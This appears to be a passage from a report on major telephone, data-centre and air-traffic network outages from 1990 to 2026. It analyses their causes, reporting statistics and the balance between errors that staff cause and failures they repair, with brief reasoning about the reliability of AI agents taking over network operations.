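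The number of people who never got through was probably much lower, since many callers tried again. AT&T completed about as many calls that day as on a typical business day, and 35 million of them went through during the outage. Businesses that depended on immediate connections still suffered. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) describes a telemarketing company in Omaha that sent about 800 employees home early and estimated that it lost at least $65,000 in revenue.

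### The DSC failures of June and July 1991

The failures of 1991 began in signal transfer points, the relay stations of the signalling network. DSC Communications of Plano, Texas, made them for the regional companies that had taken over AT&T's local telephone service in 1984. Zubairi's *To Test or Not to Test the Software* reprints a newspaper report of testimony to a congressional subcommittee in July 1991 by Frank Perpiglia, a DSC vice president. DSC had changed the software at one customer's request and sent the new version to five of the seven regional companies between December 1990 and April 1991. DSC skipped the usual four months of testing because it considered the change too small to need testing.

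Perpiglia said that the error consisted of three wrong binary digits. According to the Deseret News, a later report by DSC and Bell Communications Research found that a programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D in a 23-character line of instructions. These descriptions agree if the line was in hexadecimal, where each character stands for four binary digits, because 6 is 0110 and D is 1101, which differ in three digits. The line was a correction to an earlier mistake. The newspaper dates this correction to June, after a field test, but Perpiglia's earlier dates fit better with a failure on June 10.

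A signal transfer point should have been able to work around a minor fault, such as the loss of a circuit board. Because of the error, it instead sent out a flood of maintenance messages. Maintenance messages normally had priority, so they crowded out the messages that set up calls, and customers could not complete even local calls.

Dispater (1991), in *Phrack World News*, reprints newspaper accounts of the June 26 failures. The Bell Atlantic subsidiary that provided Washington's telephone service was increasing the traffic through one of its four signal transfer points when the machine malfunctioned at about 11:40 a.m. It should have shut down and left the work to the others, but its messages overwhelmed them. At about 11 a.m. local time in Los Angeles, one of Pacific Bell's signal transfer points sent out messages that froze the other three.

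Each regional failure was therefore a cascade, but the failures in different regions had a common cause. The machines in Washington and Los Angeles had no connection through which one group could have disabled the other. The companies used slightly different versions of the software, but every version contained the error.

The table shows the main failures. Customer minutes are the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. The figure for June 10 comes from the University of Kansas' *Reliability*, and the others come from the Deseret News.

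| Date in 1991 | Area | Customers affected | Duration | Customer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 10 | Los Angeles | 2 million homes | not given | not given |
| June 26 | Washington, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia | 5 million | 8 hours | 2,400 million |
| June 26 | Los Angeles | 3 million | 3 hours | 540 million |
| July 1 | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 6 hours | 360 million |
| July 1 | San Francisco | 2.4 million | 4 minutes | 10 million |
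| July 2 | Pittsburgh | 1 million | 3 hours | 180 million |

The customer counts are approximate. For the Washington area on June 26, TIME gives 6.3 million customers and the University of Kansas list gives 10 million homes. Duration matters as much as the number of customers. San Francisco had more than twice as many affected customers as Pittsburgh on July 1, but only about 3% as many customer minutes.

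After June 26, the telephone companies were slow to accept that the failures had a common cause. A Pacific Bell spokesman said the failures in Washington and Los Angeles were completely unrelated, adding that "someone wins the lottery every week". DSC also discounted a connection. Coincidence was a poor explanation because two networks using the same manufacturer's equipment had failed in the same unusual way within hours of each other.

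DSC sent about half a dozen engineers to each affected area, while 200 others searched for the error in Texas. On July 4 they narrowed the search to 200 lines of software, which they read by eye, and they found the error the next day. The diagnosis applied to every site, but it came 25 days after the first Los Angeles failure, and by then the same error had caused at least five more outages.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, concluded that better communication could have prevented the later failures or made them less severe. Its investigators found that none of the companies had officially notified the others of its own problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*. Key operations staff at Bell Atlantic apparently did not know that Pacific Bell's equipment had failed on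 June 10. American companies also did not know about recent failures of similar equipment abroad.

A warning after June 10 could have given Bell Atlantic 16 days to prepare, even though nobody had yet found the error and it could not be corrected. Bell Atlantic's staff might, for instance, have avoided moving traffic between signal transfer points in the middle of a working day, or planned how to isolate one that began to send too many messages. DSC would also have had an earlier reason to examine software that it had not fully tested.

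### The New York power failure of September 17, 1991

In the September failure, AT&T's staff had several hours to prevent an outage but did not know they needed to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* describes what happened at a major switching office in Lower Manhattan. Warm weather had increased demand for electricity, so at 10 a.m. the office made a routine transfer from the public supply to its own diesel generators. A faulty rectifier, a device that converts alternating current to direct current, prevented the generators from taking over. The equipment switched automatically to a battery with enough charge for about six hours.

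The change to battery power set off audible alarms and messages, but nobody acted on them. At 4:30 p.m. the staff tried to return the office to the public supply, ran into difficulty, and discovered both the faulty rectifier and the nearly empty battery. They could not repair the system before the office lost power at about 4:50 p.m.

According to Sterling, the three technicians who should have been listening for the alarms were away at a training class on the power room's alarm system. Accounts differ on how well the alarms worked. Sterling writes that the automatic warnings of low battery power had also failed. But AT&T said the day after the failure that operators at the central console should have noticed the alarms, and that it did not yet know why they had not.

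The failure blocked AT&T's long-distance calls to and from New York for about seven hours. According to Sterling, about five million calls failed, including half a million international ones. The failure also cut off communications at Kennedy, La Guardia and Newark airports. Air traffic controllers used telephone lines to talk to each other and to receive information from distant radar sites. The lines also carried their voices to the ground radio transmitters they used to talk to pilots, so radio could not serve as an independent backup.

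The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, held aircraft on the ground because it could not direct them safely. The three airports were almost completely closed for nearly four hours. At one point about 40 loaded aircraft were waiting at Kennedy, 35 at Newark and 30 at La Guardia. *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports 1,174 cancelled or delayed flights and 85,000 affected passengers. Stopping traffic kept people safe, but the FAA had no other fallback it could use at short notice.

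Kenneth Garrett, a senior vice president at AT&T, wrote to the FCC that the failure resulted from unusual circumstances that became a problem because staff had not followed existing procedures, not from an inherent flaw in any system. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future* lists the corrective steps in his letter. AT&T was testing alarms at its most critical offices and at every office with the same type of power plant, replacing older power equipment, and working with the FAA on additional backups. It had set aside $150 million for the power equipment in 1991.

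Noll (1992), in *Network Security and Reliability*, puts more of the responsibility on management, attributing all three of AT&T's major failures in 1991 to poor procedures and policies. The technicians' absence supports his view, since a company that relies on three people to respond to alarms should arrange cover while they attend a class. Garrett's account also doesn't explain how such an important office could run on its last source of power for more than six hours without anyone elsewhere in the company noticing.

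In January 1990, people were watching the network closely, but it failed within minutes and they did not know how to stop the failure. In September 1991, they had plenty of time, and a repair started that morning might have been fairly simple. The battery gave the office the slack that Perrow associates with loose coupling, but it also kept every switch working normally, so callers had no reason to complain. Bainbridge had warned about automatic equipment that hides faults in this way.

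This case therefore partly supports more automation, because machines can monitor a power supply continuously, while staff are sometimes away at training classes. But AT&T's alarms were already automatic, so a better monitor would have helped only if it could have started a repair itself or kept alerting people until someone who could start one responded.

### New rules for reporting failures

Before 1990, the FCC had played a very limited role in the reliability of the telephone network. In July 1991, after the DSC failures, it decided to create a special staff for network reliability and to require companies to report outages. It also planned to make them notify each other. After the New York failure, it prepared to ask companies for safeguards to stop a failure in one part of the network from spreading.

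Some critics wanted competing companies to carry each other's calls in an emergency. William Davidson, a business professor at the University of Southern California, argued that AT&T, MCI and Sprint had so much unused capacity that no customer should suffer from a breakdown at one of them. An industry analyst doubted that AT&T would cooperate, because backing up its competitors would make their networks more reliable and remove one of its advantages. AT&T initially refused to give out access codes in 1990, which suggests this doubt was reasonable. The FCC said that Congress would have to impose any further duty to cooperate.

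In December 1991 the FCC set up the Network Reliability Council, a group of more than 30 people that included the heads of most major telephone companies. In February 1992 the FCC adopted a rule requiring companies to report any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or longer. Companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes and send a full written report within 30 days. Albers, in *Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team Technical Paper*, dates the start of mandatory reporting to April 6, 1992, and notes that the FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers.

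The rule addressed the lack of information that had left Bell Atlantic unprepared in June 1991. It could not have prevented AT&T's January 1990 failure, which spread in minutes. But reports written afterwards could help other companies look for similar weaknesses in their own networks.

### Mechanism and frequency

The evidence about how these failures happened is fairly strong. AT&T reproduced the January 1990 failure in a laboratory, and DSC found an incorrect character in its software. The evidence about the human decisions is weaker, because much of it comes from companies defending their reputations and from journalists writing within days of the events.

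The three cases cannot show how often such failures occur. Journalists and regulators described them in detail because they were unusually large. A technician who noticed that an office was running on battery power and repaired the generator in time would have attracted no attention, and neither would a 4ESS switch that reset itself and returned to service without disrupting neighbouring switches. Without a count of these successes, no one can calculate how reliable the people or the automatic equipment were, or say whether people prevented more outages than they caused.

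GAO found that not even the FCC knew at the time how often major outages were occurring. When GAO asked the telephone companies, they reported more than 1,000 outages for 1990 and 1991.

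## Outage statistics: what people caused and what they repaired

GAO sent its questionnaire to the three major long-distance companies and the 15 holding companies that controlled more than 93% of local telephone lines. It asked about every outage in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for 15 minutes or longer. The companies reported 1,006 outages, affecting 69.3 million customers. Hardware problems caused 273 of them, software problems 198, cable cuts 157 and errors by telephone company staff 148.

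The order changes if one counts affected customers instead. Software problems affected 37.0 million customers, compared with 10.8 million for staff errors, 8.0 million for hardware problems and 6.4 million for cable cuts. One software outage in 1990, almost certainly AT&T's January failure, accounted for 21.7 million of the software total, but software would still come first without it. Ten outages, 1% of the total, each affected at least half a million customers and together accounted for 54% of all customers affected.

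Failures in shared equipment were especially large. The 618 outages in local exchanges affected an average of about 28,000 customers each, while the 14 in the signalling network affected an average of almost 700,000. Two large failures account for most of that difference, but the other 12 signalling outages averaged about 200,000 customers each.

### The first two years of FCC reports

In *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, Kuhn (1997) studied the outages that companies reported to the FCC from April 1992 to March 1994. Kuhn sorted them by cause and calculated the customer minutes for each group.

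| Cause | Outages | Share of outages | Average duration (minutes) | Customer minutes (millions) | Share of customer minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by company staff | 77 | 25% | 149 | 2,349 | 14% |
| Errors by other people | 73 | 24% | 360 | 2,416 | 14% |
| Hardware failures | 56 | 19% | 160 | 1,211 | 7% |
| Software failures | 44 | 14% | 119 | 356 | 2% |
| Acts of nature | 32 | 11% | 828 | 3,124 | 18% |
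| Overloads | 18 | 6% | 1,124 | 7,527 | 44% |
| Vandalism | 3 | 1% | 456 | 111 | 1% |

The figure for overloads is probably too high, because the companies reported every customer an overloaded switch served. Such a switch refuses new calls but does not interrupt those in progress, and many customers may not try to call anyone at the time. Kuhn also regards overloads as something companies accept instead of building more capacity, and leaves them out when considering the failures that companies could control, which are staff errors, hardware failures and software failures. Staff errors caused 60% of the customer minutes in that group.

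The low figure for software includes only errors in the programs themselves. Of the 77 outages that staff caused, 31 happened when they installed mismatched versions, made mistakes during or after an upgrade, or entered incorrect data. These 31 outages accounted for 1,130 million customer minutes, about three times as many as the 44 software failures. Most of the other outages that staff caused occurred during physical maintenance of cables, power supplies and other hardware.

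The study's results also depend on its period, which began after the large software failures of 1990 and 1991. The failure in the Washington area on June 26, 1991, caused about 2,400 million customer minutes of outage, nearly seven times as many as all the software failures in Kuhn's two years. If the January 1990 failure affected 21.7 million customers for nine hours, and half their calls got through, it amounted to the equivalent of about 5,900 million. Adding that failure alone to the table would raise software's share of customer minutes from 2% to 27%.

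A two-year study can therefore provide a good deal of information about ordinary outages but very little about rare ones. About nine out of ten such studies would record no instance of a shared fault that occurs about once in 19 years, as in the earlier example of 100 sites.

### Why most software outages were short

Of the 44 software failures, 31 occurred in recovery mode, when the software was dealing with another problem. About half of the software in a telephone switch existed to detect and correct errors, but much of it would have run only occasionally. The figures fit the January 1990 failure and support Stanley Chow's view that recovery code is a likely place for errors.

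Even so, the recovery-mode outages lasted only 87 minutes on average, compared with 188 minutes for software failures in normal operation. Kuhn says software outages were probably short because of the recovery software, which he thinks was well worth its added complexity, and because network controllers watched the switches 24 hours a day and could usually change the software while a switch was running. Manufacturers also had staff on call who could correct a switch from thousands of miles away. People ended many failures in less than an hour, and restarting the switch temporarily fixed a significant number of software outages.

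Controllers could also redirect traffic. A switch automatically tried another route when its preferred one was busy or out of service. If it ran out of alternatives, controllers could reconfigure the network, sometimes within minutes. This choice of routes is the main reason Kuhn considers the telephone network loosely coupled in Perrow's sense. But it required switches to keep exchanging information about their condition, and those exchanges spread the 1990 failure.

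The largest software outages seem to have been among the shortest. If size and duration had been unrelated, the averages in Kuhn's data would imply about 620 million customer minutes instead of the actual 356 million. Controllers may have dealt with the biggest failures first, or large switches may have had better recovery software.

The data cannot separate these explanations because Kuhn does not count how many outages people ended and how many ended automatically. Restarts are fairly weak evidence for the value of controllers, since a machine can also restart a switch. Rerouting is stronger evidence because people took over after the automatic methods failed.

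### Human error as the largest cause

A later study, *Lessons from the PSTN for Dependable Computing*, puts more emphasis on the harm people did. Enriquez, Brown and Patterson started with 203 FCC reports from 2000 and kept the 179 that let them compare the number of outages, customer minutes, and blocked calls, which are attempted calls that failed because of the outage.

| Cause | Share of outages | Share of customer minutes | Share of blocked calls |
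|---|---|---|---|
| People working for the company | 38% | 33% | 40% |
| Other people | 16% | 30% | 24% |
| Hardware | 30% | 19% | 25% |
| Software | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Nature, overload and vandalism | 9% | 10% | 4% |

Blocked calls are the best of these measures for most purposes. *Failure Data*, a slide about these records, points out that customer minutes give an outage at 2 a.m. the same weight as one at 2 p.m. The number of blocked calls reflects how many calls people were trying to make, although companies sometimes had to estimate it from normal traffic.

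Company workers ranked first on all three measures. People caused 54% of outages but 63% of customer minutes, and Enriquez and colleagues conclude from this that human errors took longer to repair. Their figures support this only for outsiders, whose errors were mostly cutting cables while digging, since company workers caused a smaller share of customer minutes than of outages.

The increase from Kuhn's 25% to 38% doesn't necessarily mean that staff had become more error-prone, because the later category includes contractors and equipment vendors as well as employees. Enriquez and colleagues also excluded four reports because their figures were out of line with the rest and might have been overestimates. If those figures were correct, excluding even one of the reports could have changed the shares substantially, since a few large outages usually account for much of the harm.

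The result fits a longer pattern in computing. *ROC Part I*, another slide presentation, lists a 1986 study of Tandem computers in which administrators' errors caused 42% of failures, and a 1999 finding that human error caused half of the failures in Oracle databases. The research project behind the telephone study set out to build computer systems that could tolerate people's mistakes, rather than trying to remove the people.

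### What a company would gain by removing people

The same staff caused many outages and ended many others, so a company that removed them would prevent their errors but also lose their repairs. Kuhn's figures allow a rough comparison. Excluding overloads, outages from all causes totaled 9,566 million customer minutes, of which staff errors caused 2,349 million. Even if removing the staff prevented all of those errors, the benefit would disappear if the remaining outages lasted about a third longer on average, for instance four hours instead of three.

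The possible benefit is smaller if AI agents take over monitoring and software work while people still maintain the cables, power supplies and other hardware. The agents could then save at most 1,166 million customer minutes, and that saving would disappear if the remaining outages lasted only 14% longer.

These calculations are too pessimistic about automation if controllers have little influence on some repairs. Splicing a cable takes about as long whether a person or a machine sends the crew. If removing the staff lengthened only the hardware and software outages, those outages would have to last two and a half times as long to cancel the benefit of preventing every staff error. However, both calculations assume that the agents would make no errors, which is very unlikely.

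Nobody can say whether an agent is safer than human staff without knowing how many changes the staff made. The FCC reports list the 31 outages that followed mistakes with software or data, but not the number of changes that went well. If staff made 100,000 changes in those two years (an invented figure), about one in 3,200 caused a reportable outage. An agent that caused an outage in one of every 1,000 changes would have produced 100 outages instead of 31.

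Reporting thresholds exclude many successful repairs from outage statistics. The FCC's records omit an outage if a controller restores service after 20 minutes, but include one if a controller's mistake interrupts service for an hour. The thresholds also exclude small mistakes that staff corrected quickly and faults that the equipment corrected by itself, so the records probably understate how much people repair relative to how much they cause, but this isn't certain. A company that compares its incidents before and after adopting AI agents will face the same difficulty.

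There is also no national network without human controllers to serve as a comparison. The FCC reports describe only the errors that remained in a system where people and automatic equipment worked together. Most were separate errors by different people in different places. Agents that run the same model could make fewer errors overall and still do more harm if they made those errors at many sites at once.

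### Recent telecom figures

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, collects reports of major telecom incidents from national authorities. It received 188 reports for 2024, the most so far (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*). User hours are calculated like customer minutes, but with the duration in hours.

| Cause | Incidents in 2024 | Share of incidents | User hours lost (millions) | Share of user hours |
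|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 113 | 60% | 548 | 31% |
| Human errors | 35 | 19% | 402 | 23% |
| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 605 | 35% |
| Malicious actions | 15 | 8% | 184 | 11% |

The division between human errors and system failures depends heavily on how national authorities classify faulty software changes and updates. These incidents caused the loss of 524 million user hours in 2024. Authorities counted 341 million of those hours under human errors and the rest under system failures. The human share of all lost user hours would be about 34% if every faulty change counted as a human error, and about 3% if none did.

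The shares of lost user hours also vary greatly from year to year. ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2020* (2021) attributes 41% of that year's lost user hours to human errors. ENISA found that the proportion was 90% in 2021, but by 2023 it was about 5%. Faulty software changes alone accounted for 2,731 million of the 3,906 million user hours lost in 2023. The proportion of incidents due to human error has been much steadier, at about 20% from 2012 to 2024. The division of lost hours in any one year probably depends heavily on a few very large incidents and how the authorities label them.

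Naydenov and colleagues suggest that European networks may be becoming more resilient, because reported incidents have increased over ten years while lost user hours have not. This is plausible, but most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds, which would also increase reports of smaller incidents.

British figures show more clearly how automatic and remote repairs can go uncounted. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, received 616 reports of incidents with non-malicious causes between October 2024 and September 2025. Hardware failures accounted for 45%, cable faults for 10% and power cuts for 9%, while 25% had no stated cause. Many of the smaller incidents had ended automatically or after a remote reset, and companies did not have to provide a detailed analysis of these. The incidents with no stated cause therefore include some that automatic recovery fixed and some that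 network controllers fixed, but the figures do not separate the two.

The number of reports had fallen from 1,518 a year earlier. Ofcom attributes much of the drop to the replacement of the old copper telephone network. Fewer customers now depend on that network, so its failures more often fall below the reporting threshold. Some companies had also changed how they ranked incidents. The number of failures may have fallen too, but probably by much less than the number of reports.

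Software errors caused only 2% of the British incidents, and faulty software changes another 1%, but a single software failure can affect a very large number of people. In July 2025 a software problem at BT disrupted calls between its EE mobile network and other networks across the country, and customers could not reach the emergency services. Ofcom opened an investigation into this and a separate nationwide failure at Three, another mobile company.

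Ericsson and Nokia supply most of the central equipment in British mobile networks. Ofcom warns that a design fault in one of their main products could affect several companies at once. Reporting rules may also hide a common cause that produces many small interruptions. According to *Regulatory Outlook*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, Ofcom has proposed to clarify that companies must report such interruptions when together they reach the reporting threshold.

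Counting the people affected by an outage has become harder in one respect, because mobile customers move around. Once a network fails, its operator cannot see how many of them would have been connected, according to the network analytics company Metricell's (2026) account of Ofcom's proposals.

### Data centres

Power failures remain the most common cause of serious data centre outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports surveys by the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres. In 2025, 45% of respondents said power was the main cause of their most recent serious outage, down from 54% in 2024. A separate survey in early 2026 asked about all IT service outages, including those that began outside the data centre. In that survey, 23% of respondents said network problems were the most common cause, and 21% said power problems were.

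The Uptime Institute does not usually treat human error as a root cause, because one failure can fit several descriptions. For example, if a generator fails to start because of a technician's maintenance mistake, the company will probably record a power failure. The 2026 survey instead asked how much human error had contributed to significant outages over the previous three years. Of the respondents, 92% said it was at least a minor factor, and they were split almost equally between minor, moderate and major.

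Failure to follow procedures was the most common form of human error, mentioned by 59% of respondents. This figure does not show why staff ignored a procedure, which may have been unclear, out of date or impossible to complete in the time available. In *Verizon outage report predictions*, Hochstein criticises official reports on telecom failures for blaming engineers in this way and drawing few lessons from the details. An AI agent might follow a written procedure more consistently than a person, but if the procedure were wrong, it could repeat the same mistake at every site.

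Donnellan and colleagues find that automated network management makes recovery easier but increases the risk of configuration errors and cascades. Their figures come from survey respondents who may know only part of what happened, and some of the samples are small. The main result on power is based on 96 answers. Of the 310 organisations that answered a question about their risk assessments, 83% examined their own data centre operations, but only 39% examined the risk that a failure at an outside supplier could affect many services at once.

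## Official inquiries: outages in which the means of repair failed too

Outage statistics seldom record whether network controllers could see a failure or reach the equipment they had to repair, but official inquiries and companies' own reports often do. In January 1990, AT&T's controllers had no remedy ready, but they could monitor their network and send commands to it throughout the failure. In several large outages since 2014, controllers lost part of their ability to monitor or control the network during the outage.

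### An alarm that understated the failure

On the night of April 9, 2014, people in seven US states dialled 911 and heard only a fast busy signal. Their calls went through a centre in Englewood, Colorado, where the company Intrado directed each one to the right local call centre. Intrado did some part of this work for about half of the country's 6,000 emergency call centres, according to *FCC Chairman Calls April's Seven State Sunny Day 911 Outage "Terrifying"*, an IEEE Spectrum article on the FCC's investigation.

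Intrado's software gave each call an identifying number from a counter, which reached its preset limit of 40 million at 11:54 p.m. Pacific time. After that, Englewood could not send calls over one type of circuit, according to the FCC's report, excerpted in *Software Glitch Caused 911 Outage For 11 Million People*. This probably explains why 81 call centres lost service while others that used Intrado did not.

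The monitoring software raised no alarm for over an hour, then classed the problem as minor. Intrado's staff were busy with alarms from a separate outage in Oregon and did not recognise how serious this one was. The low classification also prevented the automatic transfer of calls to Intrado's second centre, in Miami. The staff and the automatic fallback depended on the same severity label, so one error in it disabled both.

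Staff learned of the outage at about 2:00 a.m., when CenturyLink, the telephone company that provided 911 service in Washington State, called to pass on complaints. Both companies assumed that the Washington and Oregon outages were connected and took several hours to learn otherwise. In 1991 telephone companies had made the opposite mistake, dismissing a real connection between outages in Washington, D.C., and Los Angeles as coincidence. Staff learned how far the 2014 outage extended from complaints in other states, and at 6:00 a.m. they manually rerouted the calls to Miami.

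The outage lasted about six hours. Staff didn't know about it for the first two and spent the other four working out what it was. The transfer to Miami was available the whole time, and staff could probably have tried it without knowing the cause. It worked because Miami's software could still accept calls. If the two centres had run identical counters and shared the traffic equally, both might have reached the limit on the same night.

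More than 6,600 emergency calls failed, and over 11 million people were at risk of being unable to get help. The FCC found no sign that anyone died. The outage happened at night in calm weather, when few people needed to call.

The FCC's report, *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), also examined how the emergency system had changed. Critical Comms' *"Terrifying" 911 failure exposes deeper flaws* reported that telephone companies and call centres were contracting out more of their work, which concentrated vital functions at fewer and more distant sites. The same error in a local system would have cut off only one area. The FCC concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage and that the companies had been slow to notify the call centres. CenturyLink agreed to pay a $16 million fine, and Intrado $1.4 million.

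### Out-of-band access and the CenturyLink outage

Intrado's staff could still control their equipment once they understood the problem. Controllers usually operate distant equipment over a network, and they may be locked out if that network fails. Out-of-band access gives them a route to the equipment that does not depend on the failed network. It might be a separate management network on its own cables, or a modem that connects a router (a machine that forwards data towards its destination) to another company's telephone line. Power supplies, login systems and the telephones that staff use to talk to each other also have to be separate, since losing any of these can stop a repair.

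CenturyLink's controllers lost much of their access on December 27, 2018. That morning, according to *Summary of CenturyLink's December 27, 2018 outage* (2019), a switching module in Denver produced four malformed packets (small blocks of data). They travelled over a channel that the machines on CenturyLink's fibre network could use for management messages. The machines normally discard malformed packets, but these got through because they appeared valid, were long enough to pass a filter that dropped very short packets, were addressed to every connected machine, and had no expiry time.

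Each machine therefore sent a copy to all its neighbours, including the one that had just supplied it, according to The Register's (2019) account of the FCC's report. If every machine had three neighbours (an invented figure), the four packets would become 12 after one step, 36 after two and about 236,000 after ten. An expiry time would have stopped the copying after a certain number of steps. The packets had none, so R in the cascade model was well above one and the copies kept circulating.

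The copies overloaded the machines' processors, which stopped customers' calls and data, and flooded the machines so heavily that controllers could not reach them. In its customer report, *Final Transport IP and Local Ethernet Network Event Multiple Markets NTM000022104021*, CenturyLink acknowledged that it had lost visibility of its management network, which made the fault harder to diagnose and prolonged the outage.

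CenturyLink found and removed the Denver module about 17 hours after the trouble began, but the outage continued because existing copies of the packets were still multiplying. Because this was a metastable failure, engineers also had to break the loop. They removed the secondary channels between machines and applied a filter that changed how the equipment handled the packets, according to a customer notice in Farrell (2018), *CenturyLink Outages this morning*.

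The FCC put the CenturyLink outage at almost 37 hours. The customer notice gives start and end times more than 49 hours apart, probably because CenturyLink counted until all traffic had returned to normal. Up to 22 million customers in 39 states lost some service, and at least 886 emergency calls did not get through, according to *FCC Issues Scathing Report on 37-Hour CenturyLink Outage*.

The FCC described the cause as an equipment failure that a configuration error had made far worse. The manufacturer, Infinera, had supplied the machines with the channel switched on, and CenturyLink, which did not use the channel, had left it on. The inquiry established how the failure spread much more firmly than how it began. Slashdot's *How Malformed Packets Caused CenturyLink's 37-Hour, Nationwide Outage* noted that neither company could tell the FCC how the four packets came to exist.

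### Staff who depended on the network they had to repair

On July 8, 2022, the staff who controlled the network at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, lost both their management network and their means of talking to each other. Xona Partners, a consultancy that reviewed the failure for Canada's telecommunications regulator, published its main findings in 2024. Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. At about 4:45 a.m., staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information some routers passed to the core of the network. Routing information tells a router which path leads to each destination. The core routers received more of it than they could process and crashed within minutes.

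Rogers ran its mobile, home telephone and internet services on one core, so they all failed together. The management network also relied on that core, so staff could not reach the routers remotely. Many could not call their colleagues either, because their own phone and internet service came from Rogers, and the company had to send out SIM cards from competing mobile networks. Rogers took about 14 hours to obtain the error logs that identified the cause. The outage lasted about 26 hours and affected more than 12 million customers.

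The upgrade was initially rated high risk, but Rogers' procedure lowered the rating after the earlier phases went well. Those phases had not involved this filter, so their success was poor evidence that removing it would be safe. AT&T's software had similarly run for a month, from 1989 into 1990, before the conditions that made it fail arose.

Optus, an Australian telephone company, had the kind of protection that Rogers' core routers lacked, but its network still failed. In a submission to an Australian Senate inquiry, Optus said that its network received a large number of changes to routing information at about 4:05 a.m. on November 8, 2023, after a routine software upgrade at an international network. The changes exceeded preset safety limits on about 90 important routers, which then disconnected themselves from the core, as their settings required.

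Each router disconnected from the network to protect itself, and they all did so together because they had similar limits and received the same information. Optus could then no longer control some of them remotely, so it had to send people to several sites to reconnect or restart them. About ten million customers lost service, which returned gradually over a period of up to 14 hours. The Australian communications regulator later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency services.

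When a shared fault has to be fixed on site, each device needs a separate repair, and the repairs have to wait for a limited number of technicians. With working out-of-band access, one engineer could have sent a correction to all 90 routers at once.

The two cases suggest that a safety limit should reject excess information while keeping a control connection open. They also show that remote automation cannot easily replace people who can travel to the equipment. An AI agent in a distant data centre needs out-of-band access as much as a human controller does, and it cannot drive to the site if that access fails.

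### Two automatic processes in conflict at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage on the night of October 19, 2025, although no one had made a change just before it. The failure began in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, at AWS's largest group of data centres in northern Virginia. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory. One automatic process plans which addresses the directory should list, and three identical copies of another, which AWS calls Enactors, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the directory stays up to date if one stops.

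AWS's summary of the event sets out how two of these copies came into conflict:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the existing one and started to apply it, but it ran into unusual delays.
2. While it was delayed, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and then began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
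4. The second Enactor's clean-up process then deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use.

The deletion left the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB in that region. It also left the records inconsistent, so none of the three Enactors could apply another plan. Running three Enactors protected well against the loss of one, but it also made it possible for two working ones to interfere with each other.

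Programs could not find the DynamoDB database from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to the database's address directory within an hour, but some of their tools depended on DynamoDB. At 1:15 a.m. they restored the most important of these tools with temporary measures, and at 2:25 a.m. they restored the addresses by hand.

The outage continued after the database returned because the system that assigns work to AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. The system tried to re-establish contact with all of them at once, but its requests timed out before it could finish, so it had to queue them again and made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the machines at 4:14 a.m., which cleared the queues.

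Later that morning, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service because new servers started before their network connections were ready. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Most services had recovered by the afternoon, about 15 hours after the failure began.

AWS's engineers therefore had to restrain automation twice after repairing the original fault, much as AT&T's engineers suspended the backup signalling links in 1990. Monitoring helped the AWS engineers find the first problem fairly quickly, and they never lost access to the whole region. An AI agent that ran on AWS's servers in Virginia, or stored its records in DynamoDB, might have been unavailable during the same hours. AWS switched off the two directory processes worldwide until it could correct them, because the same conflict could have occurred in every region that used them.

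### The air traffic failure of November 13, 2026

Thirty-five years after the New York power failure, the FAA still relied on a telecommunications network that included much older equipment. L3Harris, a contractor, owned and operated the network and was replacing copper lines with fibre. Steven Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that the company had converted 3,700 lines and had 1,500 left.

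On Friday, November 13, a technician was installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. It was receiving about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, a small load for modern equipment but enough to destabilise the older parts of the network.

The trouble spread to 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reported that controllers there found radar and communications failing intermittently on both primary and backup lines. The backup lines were evidently not independent of whatever was flooding the primary ones. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported that several facilities that guide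 aircraft near airports also had problems.

The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which prevents aircraft on the ground from taking off. As in 1991, this protected people but disrupted the service. It was the first nationwide stop since a system that sends notices to pilots failed in January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026), and the longest since September 11, 2001.

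L3Harris, which operated the network, needed several hours to locate the source of the flood, according to CBS News' *During nationwide ground stop, L3Harris struggled to find location of system outage* (2026). The suspected sources were the El Dorado site and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where technicians had installed another new router a few weeks earlier. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites, as Hanson (2026) explains in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

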